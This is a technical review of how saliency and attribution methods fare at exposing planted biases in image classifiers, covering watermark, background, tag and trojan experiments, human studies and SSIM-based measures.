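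The second version was better at finding the 40 genes out of 1,000 that determined a simulated response to a drug. In another experiment, it gave credit to body mass index in a model that had never received this measurement, because the measurement was correlated with features the model did receive. That may help a biologist, but it would mislead an engineer debugging the model. Chen and colleagues conclude that being true to the model is best for most uses of explanations.

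The planted-bias test serves the engineer's purpose, so a definition based on the model's output suits it better. In their 2021 paper, Wilming and colleagues accept that a feature's influence on the output may help with debugging, but argue that nobody can interpret that influence without knowing how the features are related in the training data. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a model that uses age to correct a blood-pressure reading. A high score for age doesn't show whether age predicts the disease or only makes the reading more precise, and an auditor looking for discrimination would need to know which.

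The two definitions treat the planted cue the same way, because the experimenter made it predict the label, but they differ on the rest of the image. This difference weakens one part of the test by Zhou and colleagues, because a suppressor outside their mask can contribute to high accuracy, which they write is impossible. For example, the brightness of a photograph's edges helps show whether someone has darkened the center. The edges have no association with a random label, but a network may compare the center with them, and a faithful map would then give them part of the score. Expecting close to 100% of the score inside the mask is therefore too strict for some cues, though it is more reasonable for a watermark, which a network can recognize with little help from the rest of the image.

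### A cue that stands out in every map

A map can also highlight a planted cue for reasons unrelated to the planted bias. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Feature salience* with photographs of 4,800 cats and 4,800 dogs and a translucent watermark. In one training set, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark. In another, half of each did, so the watermark did not predict the animal. A third had no watermarks.

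They measured reliance by testing each network on all three kinds of images. The table gives the probability that a network scores a random dog as more dog-like than a random cat, where guessing would give 0.5.

| Watermarks in training | Tested on 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | Tested on 50% of each | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| 50% of each | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
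| None | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The networks in the first row relied on the watermark to recognize dogs, since they did much worse when the watermark no longer indicated a dog. The networks in the second row did equally well on all three kinds of images.

The saliency maps barely reflected this difference. Clark and colleagues tested five methods, including integrated gradients, a version of SHAP and two versions of LRP. With all three kinds of training, the watermark's area scored about twice as high as an average pixel when the watermark was present, and about average when it was absent. In a comparison of the first two kinds of network, the training set explained only 2% to 3% of the variation in this measure, while the presence of the watermark explained 61% to 70%. An edge detector also highlighted the watermark.

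Part of the effect came from how the image stored brightness. Clark and colleagues reversed the encoding, so that bright pixels had low numbers but the pictures themselves stayed the same. The SHAP method and one version of LRP then gave the watermarked area less importance with the watermark than without it. Integrated gradients did the same for the networks that had seen watermarks in training. Multiplying by the pixel values would produce this reversal.

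Some of this highlighting is accurate, because the networks trained without watermarks did worse on images that had them, so the watermark did affect their output. The networks trained with watermarks on half of each class may have used the watermark as a suppressor, subtracting it from the animal underneath. Clark and colleagues also ignored the signs of the scores, which might have distinguished evidence for "dog" from this kind of correction. But a person looking at the usual unsigned map could not have told which networks had learned the bias. A tester who examined only the biased networks would have seen the watermark highlighted and could have credited all five methods with finding the bias.

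## How well do attribution methods point to a planted cue?

Most attribution methods score a planted cue highly, but they often score irrelevant parts of the image highly too. How good the result looks depends on which mask the tester uses, how many regions the network relies on, how visible the cue is, and whether the test includes a control model.

### Birds on sky, dogs on bamboo

In an early benchmark of this kind, *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* used about 5,000 photographs each of birds and dogs. The researchers placed every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest, then trained a small convolutional network to tell the animals apart. On pictures of sky or bamboo without an animal, the network gave the matching label 97% of the time, so it had learned to use the background.

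The study uses SSIM to compare maps from 15 attribution methods with two masks. The plain mask is white over the background and black over the animal. The weighted mask multiplies the plain mask by the map that the same method produces for the background alone. The weighted mask is much more lenient because it compares each method partly with its own output. The table shows seven of the 15 methods, including the highest and lowest scores for each mask.

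| Method | SSIM with plain mask | SSIM with weighted mask |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Gradient | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| SHAP | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| PatternAttribution | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| VarGrad | 0.075 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad squared | 0.063 | 0.89 |

VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies between noisy copies of an image, came second to last with one mask and first with the other. SmoothGrad squared is the SmoothGrad map with every score squared. Squaring doesn't change which pixels have the largest scores, yet SmoothGrad got 0.63 with the plain mask, ten times as much as SmoothGrad squared.

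The formula for SSIM suggests a reason. In a window that contains only background, every pixel of the plain mask is 1. If a map has the same score μ throughout that window, its SSIM there is approximately

2μ / (μ² + 1)

This is 0.80 for a score of 0.5 but only 0.10 for a score of 0.05. Squaring makes small scores much smaller, so most of the map turns nearly black and its SSIM drops. A completely white map would get an SSIM of 1 in the same window, although it contains no information. With the weighted mask, a nearly black map is compared with another nearly black map, so SSIM is close to 1, which probably explains VarGrad's 0.98.

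The researchers compared the maps with random noise as a baseline and found an SSIM of practically zero. The methods clearly did better than noise, but an edge detector might have too. An edge detector outlines the same clouds and bamboo stems whether or not an animal is in front of them, so it would match the weighted mask everywhere except around the animal.

The paper concludes that the methods can diagnose a background bias. The SSIM scores alone are weak evidence for this, because the researchers did not calculate them for a control model trained on ordinary backgrounds, which might have produced similar maps for the same pictures.

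### Faults that have no region to highlight

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* also covers three faults that a map cannot simply point to. One is mislabeled training data. The researchers flipped the labels of 10% of the training images, then compared the map for a mislabeled image with the map from a network that had learned its correct label. The two maps had an SSIM between 0.73 and 0.99 for all the methods, so nobody could have found the wrong labels by looking at the maps. As in the label randomization test, the maps may still have been faithful, because a network can memorize a wrong label using the same features.

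Another fault was the use of unfamiliar inputs. The researchers compared maps for Fashion-MNIST clothing images from a network trained on clothing with maps from networks trained on something else. When the other network had learned handwritten digits, the two gradient maps had an SSIM of 0.70 but a rank correlation of 0.001, so they looked alike even though they ranked the pixels in unrelated orders. The guided backpropagation maps were more similar by both measures, with an SSIM of 0.81 and a rank correlation of 0.51. For the remaining fault, reinitialized weights, the researchers repeated the parameter randomization test.

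The researchers then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. They recruited the participants through a university mailing list, and more than 80% had some experience with machine learning. Participants saw four dogs at a time, with the network's predictions and a map for each, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether the network was ready to sell. In the biased network's training data, each of the ten breeds had its own background, such as a canyon for beagles and snow for Great Pyrenees. The table gives the average ratings.

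| Network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3.88 | 3.77 | 2.81 |
| Biased toward backgrounds | 2.35 | 1.98 | 3.05 |

With the gradient and SmoothGrad, the ratings fell substantially, though some participants still recommended the biased network. With integrated gradients, participants rated the biased network slightly higher than the normal one. For all three methods, most participants said the biased network's maps did not highlight the part of the image they expected, but they did not treat this as a reason to reject the network.

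They were much firmer about a network trained on random labels, giving it median ratings of 1 or 2, because they could see that its predictions were wrong. They probably saw no such errors from the biased network, since they were shown its predictions for dogs on the same backgrounds as in training.

### Two networks for the same image

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, introduced BAM, a benchmark that compares two networks. They made 100,000 images by pasting objects from ten classes, such as dogs and backpacks, onto scenes from ten classes, such as bedrooms and cornfields. Each object class appears equally often in each scene class. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene, then tested both on images with one part removed.

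| Test images | Accuracy of object network | Accuracy of scene network |
|---|---|---|
| Object on scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object on gray | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Scene without object | 9.7% | 95.5% |

Guessing would give 10%, so each network depends entirely on its own part of the image. Nobody has to know the exact score that a pasted dog deserves. It is enough that a faithful method should score the dog higher for the object network than for the scene network. Yang and Kim measure this with the model contrast score:

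Model contrast score = G(object network) − G(scene network)

G is the average score of the object's pixels after each map is rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Grad-CAM had the largest contrast among the saliency methods, followed by SmoothGrad. Guided backpropagation tended to highlight the object for both networks. It did better in Yona and Greenfeld's example maps, where it highlighted an added shape or a digit depending on the network's task.

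The contrast score favors methods whose maps are bright overall. Suppose one method gives the dog an average of 0.10 for the object network and 0.02 for the scene network, while another gives it 0.60 and 0.45. The first method's average is five times as high for the network that needs the dog, but its contrast score is only 0.08, compared with 0.15 for the second. Grad-CAM's broad, smooth patches may have raised its contrast score in this way.

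A second measure needs only the scene network. This network is slightly more accurate without the pasted object, so Yang and Kim expect the object to score lower than the piece of scene it covers, and they count how often it does. The gradient and Grad-CAM did best on this measure. The expectation is reasonable if the scores measure evidence for the scene, but an object that interferes with a prediction also affects the output. Yang and Kim reduced this problem by using only positive scores.

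A third measure uses a picture of a dog whose pixels were adjusted until adding it to a scene left all the network's class scores almost unchanged. The patch still looked like a dog. Most methods, apart from the gradient and Grad-CAM, gave the area a much higher score with the patch than without it in over 80% of the images. An engineer looking at those maps would conclude that the dog mattered. The test isn't conclusive, though, because the patch could hide some evidence and supply an equal amount of its own. The output would then stay the same even though the network was using the patch.

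The gradient did well on the second and third measures but poorly on the first. Yang and Kim conclude that the best method depends on whether a user cares more about contrast between models or avoiding false alarms.

### Networks that combine several regions

A background or a pasted dog is a single region, but a network may base its answer on a combination of regions. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, tested this with simple artificial images in a benchmark called SMERF. Each image is a black square of 64 by 64 pixels that can contain a white letter (A or B), a large white box and a small white box, in random positions. A rule sets the label. They used two simple rules and five complex ones, including these:

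- Large box (simple): the label is positive if the large box is present.
- Both boxes (complex): the label is positive only if both boxes are present.
- Conditional (complex): if the large box is present, the label is positive only if the small box is there too. If the large box is missing, B is positive and A is negative.

Kim and colleagues trained a network on each rule and tested it on every combination of objects the rule covers. Accuracy was at least 90% in each case and usually close to 100%. They then computed maps with 15 methods, counting variants, and measured the share of the total score that fell on the relevant objects. They counted a share above 50% as a success.

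With the simple rules, every method averaged above 50% except the gradient, SmoothGrad, DeconvNet and guided backpropagation. Every method's share fell when the image contained more objects, even though the rule was the same. Only one version of DeepLIFT succeeded with every combination of relevant and irrelevant objects under both simple rules.

The black background makes this test easier for some methods. Gradient times input gives every black pixel a score of 0, so when the large box is the only object in the image, it gets 100% of the score even if the network's weights are random. Integrated gradients with a black baseline has the same advantage. The four methods that did badly don't multiply by the pixel values. When Kim and colleagues replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums, every method's worst result was far below 50%, even for the simple rules.

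With the complex rules, the share on the relevant objects fell for every method. Integrated gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT averaged only about 50%, and Grad-CAM dropped further. No method succeeded for every combination of objects, except a version of LRP on the rule with both boxes. Integrated gradients highlighted nearly every object in the image under all seven rules, so a user could not have told from the maps which rule the network followed.

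Under the conditional rule, most methods succeeded when the image contained only the small box and a letter, so the letter decided the label. They failed when the large box was present and the letter no longer mattered. They seem to have highlighted the letter in both cases, which was correct only in the first.

It is also harder to say what the correct mask is for a complex rule. Take an image with the large box and the letter B but no small box. The label is negative and the mask contains only the large box. But without that box, the B would have made the label positive. Shapley values can take this into account. Suppose the probability of a negative label is 0.5 for a blank image, which the rule doesn't cover, 0 with the letter alone, 1 with the box alone, and 1 with both. Averaged over the two orders in which the objects can be added, their contributions are

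Letter: ½ [(0 − 0.5) + (1 − 1)] = −0.25

Large box: ½ [(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 0)] = 0.75

If signs are ignored, the letter should get a quarter of the total attribution and the box three quarters, so a share below 100% for the box is not necessarily a mistake. But on images of this kind, most methods gave the letter more than the box, which is wrong whether the box should get 100% or three quarters. Thirteen of the 15 methods did worst on the conditional rule.

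The choice of measure can hide such errors. Many benchmarks keep only as many of the highest-scoring pixels as the relevant object contains, then measure how well they overlap with the object. In an example from Kim and colleagues, a map scores the relevant object's pixels at 1 and an irrelevant object's pixels at 0.8. The overlap is perfect for the relevant object and zero for the irrelevant one. However, the relevant object gets 75% of the total score and the irrelevant one 24%, which is closer to what a person looking at the map would see.

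### Changing how often the cue appears

A cue that appears in every training image of a class is an extreme case. Several benchmarks vary how common or how informative the cue is, to test whether the maps attribute more to the cue when the network relies on it more.

Yang and Kim trained ten scene networks. For one network, they pasted dogs only onto bamboo forests, so that a dog identified the scene. For the others, they pasted dogs onto two scene classes, three, and so on up to all ten. To measure how much each network relied on the dog, they removed it and recorded how much the accuracy on bamboo forests fell. Accuracy dropped from 97% to 78% for the network with dogs only in the forests, and from 95% to 81% for the one with dogs in six classes. With seven or more classes, removing the dog made almost no difference, so reliance disappeared fairly abruptly. Grad-CAM followed this change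 more closely than the other saliency methods, while guided backpropagation outlined the dog every time.

In *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, Hinns and Martens (2025) trained networks to tell zebras from horses and varied the share of zebra photographs that had a watermark in one corner. They made saliency maps with a version of LRP, used a second model to divide each photograph into named parts, such as the eyes, the mane and the watermark, and ranked the parts by average score. Once 15% of the training zebra photographs had a watermark, it clearly ranked among the most influential parts.

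Accuracy changed later than the maps did. Hinns and Martens compared the networks' accuracy on clean test images with their accuracy when the zebras had watermarks, and the gap grew noticeably only after the share passed 25%. They conclude that the maps can reveal reliance that accuracy misses. But their accuracy test was not very sensitive, because a watermark on a zebra supports the right answer and a network that already recognizes zebras has little room to improve. Putting watermarks on the horses, as the spurious score would require, could have revealed the reliance sooner.

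These maps tracked the training data better than those in the watermark experiment by Clark and colleagues. This may be because the watermark never appeared on a horse, whereas 20% of the cats in Hinns and Martens's experiment had the planted cue. Hinns and Martens also averaged the scores within each part before taking absolute values, so noisy positive and negative scores canceled out.

Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) ran the most finely graded of these experiments in *Hide and Seek*. They inserted a solid block, with a different color for each class, into 0% to 100% of the training images in steps of 10 percentage points, and trained a classifier at each of the 11 rates. One sentence in the paper mentions four rates, but the table's caption and the statistics fit 11. For example, the paper reports a correlation of 0.27 with a p-value of 0.42, which is correct for 11 points. With four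 points, the p-value would be 0.73.

Tokas and colleagues tested methods that score concepts a person can name, such as "blond hair", instead of single pixels. Their own method hides the part of an image where the concept appears and measures how far the class probability falls. As a classifier comes to rely on the planted block, it should rely less on real concepts, so they checked whether the average concept score fell along with their accuracy-based measure of this shift. For their method, the correlation was 0.85 on photographs of celebrities and 0.82 on everyday scenes. For TCAV, an older method that looks for concepts in a network's internal activity, the correlations were 0.27 and −0.42, respectively.

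This experiment doesn't test whether a method can find the block, because the block was not on the list of concepts. A method can do well if its scores shrink for any reason as the block becomes more common. The winning method also has an advantage, because it hides something and watches the output, which is how testers measure reliance.

### Visible cues and missing cues

Clark and colleagues found the highest scores for the watermark in networks that had never seen one during training. If those networks were the control, the biased networks would seem to rely on the watermark less than normal. A network trained with the watermark on half of each class is a better control, because it differs from a biased network only in what the watermark predicts. The watermark scored only slightly higher in the biased networks than in this control.

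They also planted a cue that has no location: brightness. They darkened half of 15,000 animal photographs and brightened half of 15,000 vehicle photographs. The networks learned the bias, and their probability of correctly ranking a random animal-vehicle pair was 0.97 on test images with the same pattern but only 0.64 when brightness no longer predicted the class.

Clark and colleagues stored each image as three channels for hue, lightness and saturation, and measured the share of the total score that went to lightness. For four of the five methods, this share was high for bright images and low for dark ones, regardless of how the network was trained. The fifth method, DeconvNet, gave lightness a larger share for both darkened and brightened images than for unaltered ones in the biased networks, but showed no noticeable difference in the other networks. DeconvNet therefore detected this bias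 even though it had failed the parameter randomization test.

Comparing networks can also help locate a cue that nobody has marked in advance. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) divides every image into blocks, ranks the blocks by their attribution scores, and compares the rankings across three models. A permutation test then estimates whether the rankings differ more than they would by chance. The rankings would differ little for a region that stands out in every network, as Clark and colleagues' watermark did.

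An attribution map of a test image can't highlight a cue that the image doesn't contain. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a network trained on images with a planted red patch mistook a sheep without the patch for a cow, so Grad-CAM could not show the patch. The researchers instead looked for the training image that had most influenced the prediction, another sheep, and mapped which of its pixels were responsible. The map highlighted that image's red patch.

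## Can an explanation reveal a planted bias to someone who was not told of it?

An explanation can often confirm a bias that someone already suspects, but there is much less evidence that it can reveal a bias nobody suspects. Most planted-bias tests measure only confirmation. The experimenter knows that the bias is a watermark or a pasted dog, picks images that contain it, and checks whether the explanation highlights it. People who debug a real model usually don't know what bias to look for.

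Adebayo and colleagues designed their 2022 study, which introduced the spurious score, around this difference. They imagine an engineer who receives a network that detects arthritis in knee X-rays but relies on a hospital tag in the images. If she suspects the tag, she can compute a map for a tagged X-ray and check whether it highlights the tag. If she doesn't, she may look only at maps for X-rays without a tag, and she would notice the problem only if something about those maps looked wrong to her.

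### Three cues and three kinds of explanation

Adebayo and colleagues trained networks to sort hand X-rays into five stages of growth, grade knee X-rays for arthritis, and tell apart ten dog breeds in photographs. They planted one of three cues in the images of a single class: a tag reading "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. They trained five networks of each type from different random seeds and used the spurious score to verify which were biased and which were normal.

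They tested four attribution methods (the gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation) and two kinds of explanation that don't produce a saliency map. One was TCAV, which measures how much a class depends on a concept the user chooses. To test the tag, the user collects images with tags and trains a linear classifier to distinguish the network's internal activity on these images from its activity on others. The classifier's weights give a direction, called a concept activation vector, that means roughly "more tag". TCAV then measures how the class score changes when the activity moves in that direction.

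The other kind was influence functions, which explain a prediction using the training data. For a given test image, they rank the training images by how much the network's error on the test image would change if each one had more weight in training. If the top-ranked images for a tagged hand also have tags, the network has probably learned to rely on the tag.

Adebayo and colleagues defined three measures, which for saliency maps are all SSIM scores:

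- **Known-cue score:** compares a biased network's map for an image with the cue to the ground-truth mask. A high score is good.
- **Cause-for-concern score:** compares a biased network's map with a normal network's map for an image without the cue. If the score is high, an engineer who doesn't know the cue has little to notice.
- **False-alarm score:** compares the two networks' maps for an image with the cue. If the score is high, a normal network can look biased. A variant compares the normal network's map with the mask.

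They treat an SSIM of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and above 0.75 as high. The table gives the range of scores for the tag across the three sets of images.

| Method | Known cue | Cause for concern | False alarm | False alarm (mask) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.51–0.71 | 0.32–0.42 | 0.46–0.59 | 0.42–0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.49–0.76 | 0.33–0.41 | 0.47–0.64 | 0.48–0.73 |
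| Integrated gradients | 0.47–0.79 | 0.35–0.39 | 0.45–0.68 | 0.41–0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.76–0.88 | 0.64–0.75 | 0.68–0.73 | 0.61–0.81 |

### The best detector also raised the most false alarms

Guided backpropagation had the highest known-cue score on all three sets of images, so a tester without a control model would have recommended it. But it also had the highest false-alarm scores. On the dog photographs, its maps scored 0.88 against the mask for biased networks and 0.81 for normal networks, which did not rely on the tag. The method failed the randomization checks because it tends to redraw the edges in an image. A tag has many edges, so, like the watermark in the experiment by Clark and colleagues, it may stand out whether or not the network uses it.

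The other methods had the same problem. On the dog photographs, the gradient maps matched the mask slightly better for normal networks (0.76) than for biased ones (0.71). Averaged over the three sets of images, the biased networks scored higher than the normal ones by 0.13 for guided backpropagation, 0.10 for integrated gradients, 0.06 for SmoothGrad and 0.04 for the gradient. Controlling for the normal networks' scores removes most of guided backpropagation's apparent success, but the method still ranks first.

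Guided backpropagation's high scores may come partly from SSIM, which gives a dark map a high score when the mask is also dark. The mask for the tag is black except for a small area. If the tag touches 10% of the windows, an entirely black map scores about 0.90, which would beat every known-cue score in the table and also look like the worst false alarm. Guided backpropagation leaves areas without edges dark, which would raise both its known-cue and false-alarm scores.

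The same effect may exaggerate the difference between the tag and the blur. Known-cue scores for the blurred background were only 0.13 to 0.35, and Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the methods struggle with cues that are hard to see. But the mask for this cue covers the whole background, so a mostly dark map scores low here. The paper's appendix has a second table for the hand X-rays with blur. Its labels are undefined but seem to describe the same comparison, and its scores run from 0.49 to 0.92, a discrepancy the paper does not explain.

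When the researchers tested each concept by name, TCAV detected reliance on the tag and the stripes but not on the blur. It also raised fewer false alarms. When they tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist or the ulna, they found no significant difference between biased and normal networks. This doesn't show that the networks' scores were the same, but it fits how TCAV works, since the user has to think of the tag before testing it.

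A related method, ACE, is meant to remove this limitation by cutting images into segments and using them as concepts. Its first step isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

Influence functions had a similar limitation. When a network was biased and the test image had the cue, more of the top-ranked training images also had it, but someone had to choose a test image with the cue to see this. One standard quality measure counts how many of the top-ranked training images belong to the same class as the test image. This measure even improved for biased networks, so an engineer who relied on it might have trusted a biased network more.

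### A study with 200 people

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to rate how ready a dog-breed classifier was for use, on the same 1-to-5 scale as in the earlier study with 54 people. About half had trained a machine-learning model before, and 52 had no familiarity with the field. The researchers told only one of two groups that the classifier might rely on spurious cues. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, influential training images, or only the network's predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

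| Explanation | Normal network, uninformed | Normal network, informed | Biased network, uninformed | Biased network, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the informed participants who used TCAV rejected the biased network, with a median rating of 2. The uninformed group's median rating never fell below 3, the middle of the scale.

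The explanations may still have had some effect on the uninformed participants. They rated the biased network 4 without explanations and 3 with any of the three kinds, a drop the paper marks as statistically significant. With influence functions, the normal network's rating also fell from 4 to 3, so these participants may have just become more suspicious of both networks. With SmoothGrad and TCAV, the normal network's rating stayed at 4.

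A one-point difference is hard to interpret, however, because informed participants who saw only predictions, without explanations, rated the biased network one point higher than the normal one. SmoothGrad had a larger effect in the 54-person study, where the biased network relied on whole backgrounds.

### How much do two ordinary networks differ?

Adebayo and colleagues concluded from the saliency maps that attribution methods do not reveal a tag the user doesn't know about. The figures support this for guided backpropagation, whose maps for biased and normal networks were fairly similar. The other three methods had cause-for-concern scores between 0.32 and 0.42, which count as weak similarity on the paper's own scale, so their maps for biased and normal networks differed a great deal, even for images without a tag.

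But this doesn't mean that the engineer would notice the bias. She has only one network, so she can't compare its maps with those of a normal network. Even if she could, she would have to know how much the maps of two normal networks differ.

Saliency maps from two networks can differ a lot even when neither network has a planted bias. Ye and Farnia (2024), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, trained two ResNet-50 networks on separate sets of 500,000 ImageNet photographs and compared their maps for the same test images. The average structural similarity (SSIM) was 0.163 for the gradient, 0.227 for SmoothGrad and 0.270 for integrated gradients. Grad-CAM scored 0.872, but mostly because its maps consist of large blocks. The overlap between the 500 highest-scoring pixels in the two Grad-CAM maps was only 0.110, where 1 would mean the same pixels.

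Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), including Adebayo, found similar variation between networks of the same design trained separately to recognize disease in chest X-rays (*Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*). The SSIM between the networks' SmoothGrad maps was 0.176 for collapsed lungs and 0.270 for pneumonia. For collapsed lungs, only two of the eight methods scored above 0.5.

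These scores come from other images and networks, so they can't serve as an exact baseline for the 2022 study. Still, they make it plausible that a cause-for-concern score of 0.37 reflects only ordinary variation between networks. Noise also lowers SSIM, as Binder and colleagues showed. Without a baseline, we can't tell from a low cause-for-concern score whether the engineer could find the bias. Adebayo and colleagues had trained five normal networks of each type and could have compared those with each other to get a baseline.

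### Measuring bias against normal variation

Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, included such a baseline. They trained 12 normal ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet that differed only in their random seed. For each image, they then calculated how unusual another network's map was:

Anomaly score = (average distance from the network's map to the 12 normal maps) / (average distance between two normal maps)

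If the normal networks' maps differ from each other by 0.20 on average, and the tested network's map differs from them by 0.30, the anomaly score is 1.5. LPIPS measures these differences, using a trained network to estimate how different two images look to people. A method counted as detecting an abnormal network if that network's average score on 50 ordinary photographs was higher than that of each of the 12 normal networks.

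Four of the 24 abnormal networks could use a spurious cue, because Denain and Steinhardt had written the number of the correct class in the corner of 10%, 30%, 50% or all of these networks' training images. Six had a backdoor, which makes a network give wrong answers whenever a planted pattern appears. Three were trained without images of a particular class, such as backpacks, and one was trained on photographs with blurred faces. The other ten were trained in ways that usually lowered their accuracy, and the attribution methods detected nearly all of those. The table shows how many of the remaining 14 each method detected.

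| Method | Class number (4 networks) | Backdoor (6) | Missing class or blurred faces (4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 1 | 3 | 0 |

Integrated gradients detected all four networks with the spurious cue, even though none of the 50 photographs had a number on it. This is some of the best evidence that maps of ordinary images can contain signs of an unknown bias. The test does not flag every unfamiliar network, since no method detected the four in the last column. But a detection shows only that a network is unusual, so the user would still have to work out why. The test also requires a dozen normal networks, which few engineers have.

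Denain and Steinhardt also tested whether the anomaly score was higher for images that triggered the unusual behavior. They mixed 40 such images with 40 ordinary ones and calculated the probability that a random triggering image scored higher than a random ordinary one. For the backdoors, this probability was at least 94% with every attribution method. On ordinary photographs, integrated gradients had missed five of the six backdoored networks, probably because a backdoor has little effect until its pattern appears. Someone who already had images that triggered a backdoor could therefore use the maps to confirm it, but the maps often didn't reveal one from ordinary images alone.

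For the class numbers, integrated gradients reached 77% to 85% when some of the training images had a number, but 42% when all of them did, which is no better than guessing. This may be because a network trained only on images with numbers also behaves strangely when the number is missing, so its maps look abnormal for both groups of images.

Denain and Steinhardt made their tests easy on purpose. Real networks differ in much more than their random seed, and half of the backdoors affected 30% to 50% of the training images. Failing these tests is therefore stronger evidence against a method than passing them is evidence for it.

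### Training a classifier to recognize biased networks

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied directly to the 2022 study in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*. They replaced the human user with a classifier that takes an explanation and predicts whether it came from a biased network. The explainer divergence score is the classifier's accuracy on networks not used to train it, and a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

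The idea comes from information theory. If half the explanations come from biased networks and the classifier is as good as possible, its average loss in bits is

Loss = 1 − D

where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how different two distributions are. If biased and normal networks produce the same distribution of explanations, D is 0 and the loss is one bit, as for a coin toss. If their explanations never overlap, D is 1 and the loss is 0. Real classifiers are rarely good enough for this formula to hold, so Cardozo and colleagues use accuracy instead.

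The cues were a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe, and noise over the whole image. For each cue, the researchers trained 100 biased and 100 unbiased networks to name simple shapes. They trained the classifier on the explanations from 70 networks of each kind and tested it on those from the other 30. The table gives the scores for integrated gradients on two collections of computer-made images, dSprites (flat shapes) and 3dshapes (solid objects). "Unrelated images" are test images that don't contain the cue and belong to classes that never had it in training.

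| Cue | dSprites, all images | dSprites, unrelated images | 3dshapes, all images | 3dshapes, unrelated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.80 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stripe | 0.83 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The maps contain information about the bias even when the cue is absent. Cardozo and colleagues say people often can't see this information, and suggest that researchers look for ways to extract it.

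Unlike the engineer, though, the classifier had learned from the maps of 70 networks with exactly this bias, each correctly labeled. The cue was missing from some of the images, but the classifier had been trained on many examples of its effects.

The classifier may also have used something other than what the maps are supposed to show. Cardozo and colleagues made artificial "ideal" maps that highlight only the stripe when a network uses it and only the shape otherwise. On unrelated images, these maps scored 0.49, because a biased and an unbiased network would both use the shape. Real maps scored up to 1.00 on such images, so the classifier must have picked up some other difference between the networks. The unbiased networks had trained on clean images, so the difference could come from seeing the cue in training rather than relying on it. It would help separate the two to train the unbiased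 networks on images with the cue spread evenly over the classes, like the control in the watermark experiment by Clark and colleagues.

Cardozo and colleagues also used artificial maps to criticize the 2022 measures. Maps of pure noise had a divergence score of 0.51, as they should, but a cause-for-concern score of 0.996. This is surprising because Adebayo and colleagues had found an SSIM below 0.00023 for two images of random noise. The high score may be due to scaling, because the small constants in SSIM dominate when a map's values barely vary compared with the range set in the software. Two unrelated noise maps reach 0.996 if their standard deviation is about 0.1% of that range, which could happen if the values ran from 0 to 1 and the range was set to 0 to 255. Even so, the high score is another reason to report a baseline with every SSIM score.

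### Finding a trigger without example images

Sometimes the user has no image that contains the cue. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) compared attribution methods with tools that use the network itself to construct new images. They planted 12 trojans, which are backdoors with triggers a person can recognize, in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Four triggers were small pictures pasted into a photograph, such as a smiley face that made the network classify the image as "bullfrog" 95.8% of the time. Another four changed the style of the whole photograph, making it look as if it were made of jellybeans or wood grain. The last four were real objects, such as a fork, which made the network classify the image as "cicada" 30.8% of the time.

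Casper and colleagues gave the attribution methods an advantage by using photographs that already contained a pasted trigger. They used 16 methods to compute maps for 100 such photographs, on both the ResNet-50 and a VGG network with the same trojans. They then measured the correlation between each map and the trigger's position, and did the same with an edge detector.

Only occlusion, used here to make the maps, consistently beat the edge detector. The gradient, LIME and a few others did slightly better on average, and the rest did not. Denain and Steinhardt read the same results as showing that most methods roughly located the triggers. But a user could have done that without looking inside the network, because a pasted smiley face stands out. Like the winning method in the experiment by Tokas and colleagues, occlusion also had the advantage of resembling the way testers measure reliance.

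The construction tools, called feature synthesis methods, don't need a photograph that contains the trigger. Typically, a program starts with a random patch, pastes it into many photographs, and adjusts it step by step until the network classifies them all as "bullfrog". If the patch begins to look like a smiley face, the user has a clue about the trojan. Some tools adjust the input of an image generator instead of single pixels, which gives more recognizable results. A new tool called SNAFUE constructs patches and then searches a collection of real images for ones that affect the network in the same way.

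Casper and colleagues tested nine tools in a survey of 1,000 people. Nine groups of 100 each saw images from a different tool, and a tenth group saw the images from all nine. For each trojan, participants had to pick the true trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. People using the best tools did much better than guessing, but no tool helped them find the trigger more than half the time on average. No tool worked for the style triggers. The group that saw all nine sets of images did best, though not by a statistically significant margin.

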